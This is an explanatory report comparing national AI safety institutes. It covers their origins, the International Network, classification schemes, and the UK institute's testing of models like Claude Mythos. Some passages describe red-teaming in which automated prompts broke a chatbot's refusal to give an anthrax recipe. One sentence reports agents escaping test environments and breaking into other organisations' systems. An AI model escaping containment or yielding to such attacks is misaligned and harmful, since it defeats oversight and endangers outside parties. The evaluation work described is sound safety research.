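# Types of national AI safety institute and what they mean for comparing countries

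## What is a national AI safety institute, and why are institutes compared?

A national AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body with a technical mandate on the risks of advanced AI. It focuses mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some institutes have "safety" in their names, some have "security", and some have neither. Their work also varies. Some institutes test models with their own staff, while others write test methods, fund research or coordinate existing agencies.

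The usual argument for having a national AI safety institute is that companies understand their models far better than governments do. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Some of the testing may also be work that only a state can do. *AI Safety Institutes*, a mid-2024 post on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that certain tests touch on national security and need people authorised to handle sensitive information.

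### From a British taskforce to an international network

National AI safety institutes follow a British example. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most advanced AI models, and that September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. This body has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025, and this report calls it the UK institute. The United States announced its own institute, also in November 2023, inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. That institute has since been renamed too, and this report calls it the US centre. Japan set up an institute in February 2024.

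*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one cluster. All were technical government bodies with a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. It is harder to say what counts as an institute outside this cluster. The paper's October 2024 list also includes the EU, Singapore, France and Canada, although several of their bodies did not call themselves safety institutes. It includes them because other analysts grouped them with the institutes, their own governments sometimes described them that way, and they filled the role of an institute at international meetings. The last reason is weaker than it looks, since a government can send a representative to a meeting without having an institute.

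The meetings grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where a group of governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes based on it. The membership took a few months to settle, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and looked like potential members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the final place. Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

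The ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Accounts differ on when the group was founded. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* dates the founding to the Seoul summit in May 2024, while the members' own account, in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, dates it to the November meeting. The group was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK is its Coordinator for 2026.

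Australia was a member before it had an institute. Its government later announced one for 2026, under the industry department, as Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* reported.

| Member of the International Network | Body | First public step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK institute | Announcement, November 2023 | Araujo and colleagues |
| United States | US centre | Announcement, November 2023 | Araujo and colleagues |
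| Japan | Institute within the Information Technology Promotion Agency | Launch, February 2024 | Araujo and colleagues; CSIS |
| European Union | AI Office, which is also a regulator | Launch, early 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, part of Nanyang Technological University | New role for an existing centre, May 2024 | Araujo and colleagues; CSIS |
| Canada | Canadian institute | Pledge of money, April 2024 | CSIS |
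| South Korea | Institute within a public electronics research institute | Announcement, May 2024 | CSIS |
| France | At first an evaluation programme of two public research bodies | Announcement, May 2024 | CSIS |
| Australia | Institute within the industry department | Announcement of a 2026 start | Information Age |
| Kenya | None known | No stated plan in autumn 2024 | CSIS |

The international AI safety network's membership list is not a list of institutes, because it includes Kenya. Kenya's delegate in San Francisco was Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Two years later, no plan for a Kenyan safety institute had surfaced. Kenya does have a national AI centre, which Thigo opened in December 2025 at JKUAT, a public university, but its stated purpose is to build AI skills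 and resources across Africa. In August 2026, Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* reviewed the country's AI strategy, a bill and a draft policy. The main new body in the bill was an AI commissioner, which would be an oversight office rather than a technical institute. Even that now looks doubtful, because a Senate committee recommended in December 2026 that the bill be dropped until a national policy is in place, according to Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026). Meanwhile, Thigo has been working with the UK, Australia and others on an AI safety declaration, which Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) links to a particular concern with protecting children. Kenya's seat therefore seems to reflect its diplomatic work on AI safety.

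Conversely, Germany has an institute but no seat of its own in the institutes' network. Its National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. For now it is a virtual institution that borrows staff from the Federal Office for Information Security, which covers attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers unintended failures. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its permanent scope, legal form and location as open questions, though joint statements with the UK and France suggest that it will eventually join the network. Other countries may well have created institutes in 2026, but Germany's is the only new one that is easy to document.

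### Capacity, mandate and output

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, evaluators might give a model several simulated computer networks and count how many it breaks into.

A standard is a shared written rule for how to do something, which others can adopt by choice or because a law requires it. A template for evaluation reports would be one example. The International Network's members already agree that evaluators should state the purpose of each evaluation and report each one separately. When they met in San Diego in 2025, they had not agreed on how flexible such a template should be, which suggests the work is still at an early stage.

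Capacity is what an institute can do with its people, money, computing power, access and legal powers. In April 2026, for example, the UK institute was able to publish findings on Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from public release, six days after the company announced it. Capacity is hard to observe directly, so people use indicators, which are observable numbers or facts that stand for it. One indicator is the further £120 million that the British government promised its institute in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

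Indicators such as budget and headcount can miss a great deal, because an institute can lose and regain the ability to test a given model while both stay the same. In September 2026 the UK institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the newer Mythos 5.1. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* covers both, and adds that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the minister named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of them.

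Capacity is also easy to confuse with mandate, which is what a government has told its institute to do. The UK institute's early mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Another country could adopt the same mission without becoming any better able to test AI systems. Germany's institute is the clearest example of this gap. It is meant to assess both the risks and the opportunities of advanced models, advise the federal government and work with partners abroad on common standards, but it started with whatever resources two existing agencies could spare. The EU AI Office is harder to classify because its legal powers to request information from developers and impose penalties are part of both its mandate and its capacity. Even there, the power to demand technical documents is of little use without staff who can interpret them.

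Output is what an institute has produced, such as test results, guidelines or software. It is better evidence than a mandate, but an institute can be credited with work that others did. CSIS noted that some of the work on members' lists was older than the institutes. Japan's AI Business Guidelines, for example, came from the economy ministry, and the Japanese institute built on them. Output also lags, so a new institute may have hired well and still have nothing to publish for a year. An institute whose work touches national security may never publish its most important work.

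### What people use comparisons for

Comparisons between institutes are probably most often used to argue for a bigger one. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies wrote to the US Congress, asking it to give the US centre a legal basis and resources. Part of their case, as CSIS quotes it, was that other nations were setting up their own institutes. Similar arguments appeared in the German debate of June 2026. The dpa-AFX news report *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* pointed out that many countries already had such institutes and that the German government had at first lacked access to Mythos. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, cited the UK institute as a model. When the German institute opened in August, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, presented it as a basis for catching up internationally, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches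 KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

Arguments like these rely on a very loose comparison. The fact that other countries have institutes gives a country some reason to want one, but it is much weaker evidence about how large the institute should be. To judge that, one would need to know what the foreign institutes do with their money and whether the country wants the same work done.

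People also compare institutes to check whether governments have kept their word. Pralle and colleagues present the German decision as carrying out a commitment from Seoul, where the signatories undertook to support the development of institutes and networks between them. That commitment is easy to meet. The Seoul wording describes the institutes' role as facilitating "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". Because of the "and/or", a country with a small office that writes guidelines and has never tested a model has arguably done what it promised. Anyone who wants to check for testing capacity in particular needs a stricter standard than the one the governments signed.

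Comparing institutes matters most directly for deciding who belongs to the International Network and who leads it. Around the time of the Network's first meeting, CSIS made two proposals that depend on such comparisons. The first was that the Network stay open to new countries but could require them to show a minimum level of expertise and capacity before joining. Others could take part through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20. The second was that members' influence should, in the long run, be proportional to the time, money, expertise and other resources they contribute, partly to encourage governments that wanted more say to invest more. CSIS expected the US and UK institutes to lead as a result, and it openly wanted the United States to lead.

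CSIS argued that the members were a good basis for cooperation because their funding, staff and functions were so similar, with a few exceptions such as the much larger British budget. But weighting influence by contribution only makes a difference if the members differ a lot. It also requires a common unit, and CSIS did not explain how to compare a year of one country's test results with another country's money, or with guidelines that everyone ends up using.

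The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, published the other proposal. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, wanted tiers instead of a sliding scale:

- Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything that members share, and in return they would help to run the Network and keep strong cybersecurity.
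- Associate members would be countries whose government work on AI safety is still at an early stage. They would join working groups and get some of the shared resources, and could follow decisions without a vote.
- Observers would include other countries, international organisations, universities and companies, which would give expert advice on particular projects.

A small secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating places for other core members.

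Tiers are easier to apply than proportional influence because they only require deciding whether a country meets a threshold. They would not cleanly rank countries by capacity, though, because Adan and colleagues also meant the associate tier for countries that do substantial AI safety work but that core members might not want to work with closely, because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitics. They discussed Chinese participation in those terms. An outsider could not tell whether a country was in the associate tier because it lacked technical capacity or because core members were wary of working with it. Adan and colleagues also worried that it would be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to gain membership, and mentioned regional institutes as an alternative.

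Neither proposal sets a numerical threshold, and some countries are already hard to classify. Kenya is one of the ten members, but under the IAPS criteria it would be an associate at best. Germany has a named institute, but it is a virtual body with staff on loan from two agencies. Whether it counts as "established" depends on whether one looks at its mandate, capacity or output.

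## How can the institutes be sorted into types?

Researchers have been classifying AI safety institutes since 2024, when most were only a few months old. The published schemes use different criteria, including founding date, planned functions, legal powers and role in joint tests. They often group the institutes differently, and none was designed for judging whether two institutes' budgets or staff numbers can be compared.

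### Classifications by origin

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" that shares three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation is part of all three, since research produces the tests, standards can draw on them, and governments can exchange the results. The paper classifies the other bodies by how closely they resemble this group. It describes the EU AI Office as contemporary but distinct, the Singaporean and Canadian bodies as potentially similar, and the French one as a possible new trend that gives more weight to innovation.

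The first wave is a reasonable historical category, but it groups institutes that do quite different work. The paper itself distinguishes upstream institutes, which help to develop tests and benchmarks, from downstream ones, which take up evaluations that others have developed. Araujo and colleagues expected the UK institute and the US centre to be upstream. They expected Japan's institute to be downstream because it planned to use other institutes' research and had announced that it would do no research and development itself. They thought the EU and Canada might end up downstream too. These were mostly forecasts, since only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then.

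All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* extends the scheme to a second wave that includes India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel. Araujo and colleagues had instead used the idea of a second wave for institutes that might give innovation and the benefits of AI more weight alongside safety. The two definitions don't cover the same institutes, because a country can found its institute late and still copy the British model.

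The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank called ICFG in 2024, sorts the institutes by whether governments built a new body or repurposed an old one. Its explainer, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, counts the British, American and Japanese institutes as new, and the EU AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre as repurposed. It suggests that new bodies may be faster and more flexible, while repurposed ones may benefit from existing processes and expertise. Singapore fits this pattern awkwardly, because its work grew out of a model from 2019 and its testers had already attacked a frontier model to find weaknesses (red-teaming).

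CFG links this difference to two strategies for governing AI. A reactive government collects information about where the technology is going before it commits. A proactive government picks an outcome early and tries to steer towards it. CFG would like governments to start reactively and be able to switch quickly once they know more, and sees the institutes as a way to make that possible. The distinction is useful for thinking about policy but does little to sort institutes, because the same test results could help both a government that is still waiting and one that has already decided to regulate.

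### Classifications by function, host and power

CSIS made the most detailed list of functions. It reviewed public statements by the institutes and by government officials, and recorded which of nine functions each member of the International Network had or planned to have:

1. Doing research, mostly technical, on AI safety tools
2. Developing evaluation tools and distributing them
3. Testing and evaluating AI systems
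4. Publishing safety standards and guidelines
5. Making its research and guidelines known to the public
6. Forming consortia of researchers, experts and other interested parties
7. Promoting the adoption of safety guidelines abroad
8. Investigating breaches of domestic regulations
9. Encouraging AI innovation at home

Most members planned to focus on the first seven functions. Only the EU had a regulatory role, and its AI Office had the most functions.

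This overlap is a weak basis for comparing institutes, because the list records whether an institute has a function, not how much of its work the function takes up. An institute with forty testers and one standards expert would get the same two ticks as one with those numbers reversed. Ticks can also depend on how the coder defines a word. CFG gave Japan's institute a single role, research and development, which the institute had said it would not do. CFG probably counted studies of how to design evaluations as research, and the institute probably didn't.

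Shorter lists of roles come closer to a set of types. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop in Oxford whose participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards or coordinate third parties. The participants were discussing possible roles, though, and one institute could take on all three.

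Institutes can also be sorted by host body, which is easier to observe. CSIS noted that the US, UK and Japanese institutes sit in government agencies or departments concerned with technology and standards, while the South Korean and Singaporean ones sit in publicly funded research organisations. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) similarly separates institutes within government departments from those independent of government. The host probably affects hiring, procurement and who sets priorities. It is a weaker guide to the work itself, since a research organisation can run tests and a ministry can fund research.

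The newer classifications mostly sort countries rather than institutes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national capacity against lists of criteria. A country meets one criterion for research capacity if it has a national AI safety research institution, a laboratory or a dedicated research programme. This criterion works for checking whether a country does safety research at all, but it hides the differences that matter for comparing institutes.

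Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, sort the rules on evaluation in places that host no frontier developer, so the United States and China are missing. They find four families:

- In the EU, binding law requires developers to test certain models.
- In the UK, Japan and Canada, the state builds the capacity to evaluate, and developers take part by agreement.
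- Singapore and India publish methods that nobody has to use.
- In Australia and the United Arab Emirates, what force the duties have comes from bodies that already had authority for other reasons, such as government purchasers and financial supervisors.

This grouping is a good guide to what follows from a test result, but it puts the UK and Canada together even though their records of testing models look very different.

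*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies what each member of the International Network did in the network's three published joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. A member counts as a lead if it led an exercise or part of one, as executing if it ran models without leading, and as contributing if it had some other recorded role, such as translating prompts or checking the automated scores.

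The UK and Singapore led and ran models in all three exercises. The US and Japan each did so in one. Australia ran models in two exercises without leading, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran models in one without leading. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs. Canada mostly did translation, annotation and language analysis in Cantonese and Farsi, plus some analysis of the cybersecurity tests.

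This is better evidence than a mission statement, but it has gaps. The pilot report named only its three leads, and a missing record doesn't prove that a member ran no tests. The roles may also reflect how members divided the work, so an institute that could run models might have agreed to translate prompts instead. Australia ran tests in 2025, before its institute existed, so the coding describes what a country's public bodies could contribute, which may differ from what its institute does.

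### Four types and a rule for telling them apart

For comparing institutes, the most useful thing to know is what most of an institute's money and staff are for. That suggests four types:

- An **in-house evaluator** mainly tests models with its own staff and tools.
- A **standards and measurement body** mainly develops test methods, guidelines and voluntary standards for others to use.
- A **research-funding programme** mainly pays for or hosts research, usually at universities or public laboratories.
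- A **coordination network** mainly joins existing agencies or laboratories, and has few or no technical staff of its own.

Nearly every institute does several types of work, so this report classifies each one by the work it would give up last if the government halved its budget. An institute that would give up its grants and guidelines to keep its testing team counts as an in-house evaluator, even if it publishes more guidelines than test results.

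Applied literally, the rule would classify almost every institute as a coordination network. Attending meetings and answering emails from other agencies cost very little, so they would continue after nearly any cut. The rule should therefore apply only to work that takes up a substantial part of the budget or staff. An institute is a coordination network if its own staff mostly do coordination and its partner bodies do the rest of the work.

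No institute has published an answer to the question, so the classifications below are judgements based on each institute's stated tasks, what it has said it won't do, its host organisation and its record in the joint tests. How an institute responded to an actual budget cut would be better evidence than any of these.

| Institute | Main type | Secondary functions | Host body | How doubtful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
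| UK institute | In-house evaluator | Safety research, grants, coordinating the International Network | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Clear |
| US centre | Standards and measurement body | Testing models under agreements with developers | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Doubtful: testing might outlast standards work |
| Japan's institute | Standards and measurement body | Some testing, Japanese-language analysis, domestic coordination | Information Technology Promotion Agency | Fairly clear |
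| South Korea's institute | In-house evaluator | Research, Korean-language analysis | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Doubtful: the host is a research organisation |
| Singapore's institute | Research-funding programme | Leading joint tests, building test tools | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Doubtful: its joint-test record is that of an evaluator |
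| Canadian institute | Research-funding programme | Language analysis, planned testing of frontier models | Federal government, with separate academic and government research arms | Doubtful: testing is growing |
| France's institute | Coordination network | Designing and running tests | Existing public bodies, including Inria and LNE | Doubtful: partners do substantial technical work |
| Germany's institute | Coordination network | Advising government, assessing models | Federal Office for Information Security and Federal Network Agency | Clear for now, but the set-up is temporary |
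| Australia's institute | Unclear | Unclear | Industry department | Too new to classify |
| Kenya's team | Unclear | Designing test tasks, Kiswahili analysis | Unclear | Doubtful whether an institute exists |
| Indian and Swiss bodies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Little evidence beyond their names |
| EU AI Office | None of the four for the whole office; in-house evaluator for its safety unit | Codes of practice, enforcement | European Commission | Doubtful: see below |

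The US centre is probably the doubtful case that matters most. Its host, NIST, is a measurement agency, and Araujo and colleagues found that the centre explicitly planned to help set standards at home and influence them abroad. But it also had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by August 2024, and it ran an evaluation in 14 languages in the pilot joint test. If it faced a large cut, it might well keep the testers, because other parts of NIST already work on AI standards and could continue without it. The table lists it among the standards bodies because turning tests into methods that others can use is closer to NIST's purpose. This classification could easily be wrong, and comparing the British and American testing teams would still make sense.

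Singapore's institute is hard to classify for the opposite reason. The Digital Trust Centre started in 2022 as a university research centre, with a set-up grant of S$50 million. If it lost half its funding, it would presumably keep research as its core. Yet no member has a stronger record in the joint tests. In February 2025, Singapore tested two openly available models in ten languages on its Moonshot platform, wrote the guide for annotators and led the analysis. Some of this capacity may belong to its partners, since CFG lists a communications agency and the AI Verify Foundation alongside the centre. Whether Singapore is an evaluator therefore depends partly on whose staff count as the institute's.

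The Canadian institute may be changing type. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research programmes while another does research directed by the government. The National Research Council had recently advertised for a function to evaluate frontier models. Canada's 2026 strategy also promises to expand the institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. If most of the new money goes to testing, the table's entry will soon be out of date.

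France's entry covers its national institute, INESIA, which the encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* dates to 31 January 2025. In the agent exercise that July, France contributed new tasks and tools and ran its own variations of the tests. That is a lot for a coordination network, but existing laboratories can do such work even if the institute itself has few technical staff.

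Kenya is even harder to classify. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues describe a Kenyan AI Safety Institute with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years but no dedicated computing power, yet no such institute is known to have launched. According to the joint-test reports, Kenyan staff built ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, and Singapore ran them. This could be the work of an institute or of a small team inside another body.

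### Does the EU AI Office need a type of its own?

The EU AI Office is the hardest case for the scheme because it can compel developers to act. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission, acting through the Office, has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (veda.ng).

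Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request documents and information from a provider. If that isn't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to request access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Article 93 then allows it to request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

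Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only the EU AI Office could act on its findings. The UK institute tests what companies choose to submit and cannot order a change to a model.

The Office is still developing its own capacity to test models. The Commission has committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, which suggests that it did not consider the existing one sufficient. In the meantime, the Office buys outside help in five areas of systemic risk. One is the risk that people lose control of an AI system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing that risk.

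CFG argued in September 2024 that the Office was not a safety institute, because it was the only body in the network with regulatory powers, had the broadest scope, and had grown out of existing structures. CFG also thought that the Office's original purpose was to implement the AI Act, and that the Commission had given it the duties of a safety institute only after the network was announced. Such a body might struggle to win companies' trust while also enforcing rules against them. CFG pointed to slow early hiring as a sign of this problem, and suggested that the Office concentrate on enforcement and leave safety research to a new institution, perhaps a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory.

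Several other accounts include the Office because of what its safety unit does. CSIS expected the unit to perform most of an institute's functions, and *AI Safety Institutes* describes similar responsibilities alongside the Office's main job as a regulator. Ziosi and colleagues write that the unit itself, Unit A3, may play an institute's role. Araujo and colleagues add that the Office has technical partnerships with other institutes and represents the EU at their meetings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the EU among places with safety institutes or "their equivalents".

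The joint tests provide some evidence that the Office's role goes beyond diplomatic representation. In February 2025 the Office was listed as a participant, but the record of its contribution was vague. By July it was running cybersecurity evaluations and analysing the records, which is ordinary work for a safety institute, although it had no part in designing the tests. CFG's point about origins would also exclude Singapore, which repurposed an existing body too, yet CFG still treats Singapore's body as an institute.

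CFG is right about the Office as a whole, though. If the Commission had to halve the Office's budget, it would probably cut enforcement last, because the AI Act requires the Commission to supervise these models and nothing similar requires it to join international tests. None of the four types describes a body that puts enforcement first, so one could add a fifth type, the regulator, for the Office.

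A separate "regulator" type doesn't seem worthwhile at the moment, because it would have only one member and leave nothing to compare it with. More importantly, legal power and main activity are different properties, and a country can assign them to different bodies. South Korea's AI law places binding evaluation duties on developers, but the Korean institute has no enforcement powers. Treating "regulator" as a type would make the Korean and European testing teams look more different than their daily work may be. The term is also unclear in practice. Schwab and colleagues code the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes as dedicated AI regulators, but report that none of the five can enforce anything.

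It is better to compare only the Office's safety unit with the institutes, which rules out using the budget and staff of the whole Office. The unit can be classified provisionally as an in-house evaluator, since it buys some of its expertise from outside and its tests may increasingly serve enforcement cases. Legal powers should be recorded separately for every body, because the unit can, if necessary, use a legal right to evaluate a model, whereas the UK institute has to rely on an agreement.

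A fifth type would be useful if several countries gave enforcement powers to the bodies that test models. That was still some way off in mid-2026. Schwab and colleagues found draft laws in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya that would create binding evaluation duties, but none had passed, and an ordinary regulator could enforce such duties on developers without changing what a safety institute does.

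## How does an institute that tests AI models itself work?

The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of an in-house evaluator. In October 2026 its website still described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That may be out of date, because *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) had already placed the AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. The institute mostly works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

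### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute needs a developer's agreement to evaluate a model before release. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, describes the testing as "voluntary collaboration" and says that the institute had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some models before release, despite companies' promises at Bletchley Park (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). It is hard to know how common this is now. When an MP asked about xAI's model, the government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute can access (Narayan, 2026, *Grok*).

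Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express. The published evaluation covers only cyberattacks, which were the obvious risk to test first given Anthropic's reason for holding the model back.

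The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these challenges test single skills, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

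The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to take over. The institute had built one called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. It took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished the range. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

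Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the AI Security Institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If they were independent, a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved, since no model had finished that range before.

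The result also depends on how the institute set up the test. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score. But the ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the test easier. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. Another institute could test the same model with a different budget and get a very different score without either institute making a mistake.

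Tests like these measure what a model can do when told to attack, while red-teaming of safeguards measures how hard it is for a user to get dangerous help from a model that is supposed to refuse. In one session that The Indian Express describes, four testers asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time needed to get around safeguards rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, although the testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system.

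The testers then give their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. Testing before release is probably most useful at this stage, because the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. The public sees little of this stage because the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

Two days after the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview, ministers cited them in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. In its post, the institute referred readers to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, for advice on basics such as security updates and access controls.

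### What the testing requires

The institute could publish within a week of Anthropic's announcement because it had built the tests in advance. Building tests takes a lot of specialist work, and models can quickly become too capable for them. After the Mythos evaluation, the institute said it needed ranges with proper defences. It spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy, and an OpenAI model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

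Running the models was cheap by comparison. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A hundred runs at either price would cost less than one specialist's annual salary. Other work, such as running large open models on the institute's own machines, needs more computing power. But for evaluations like this one, the scarce resource seems to be people who can build a realistic network and understand what a model did inside it.

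The institute has recruited from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, far more than most British civil servants, but The Indian Express reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The institute is therefore hard to copy with money alone, because a new one would also have to give highly paid researchers a reason to accept a large pay cut. Early access to unreleased models may well be one such reason.

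Links to security agencies give the institute access to the sensitive knowledge that some tests require. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave this access as a reason for governments to run such tests. Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon, for example, requires knowing which details are dangerous. The agencies also supply staff and advice. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the NCSC helped to review Zero Energy's security design.

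Evaluators need secure facilities to protect this knowledge and the developers' unreleased models, and increasingly to contain the models too. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* recounts that Anthropic admitted in 2026 that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Even a well-funded evaluator makes mistakes in building these environments. The institute disclosed that a misconfigured router in the Zero Energy range let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the range somewhat easier than intended.

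Testing software is the easiest part for other countries to obtain. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, under a licence that lets anyone use it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes already do. Inspect saves them from writing the basic code themselves and makes it easier to repeat each other's tests. It doesn't include the more sensitive tests or a model to run them on.

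The type of access to a model can also vary. In the Zero Energy runs, the models had none of the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Ordinary customers can't buy a model in that state, so tests like this depend on the developer's help. Even with that help, the institute's researchers don't learn how the companies train their best models, so they can observe what a model does but have much less evidence to explain why.

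### The 2026 dispute over British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations. The UK institute did not get access, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, repeating Anthropic's point that no foreign organisation had access. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

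The letter left open why Anthropic treated the two models differently. A rule about American customers doesn't explain it. Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, yet the institute was allowed to test it, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted.

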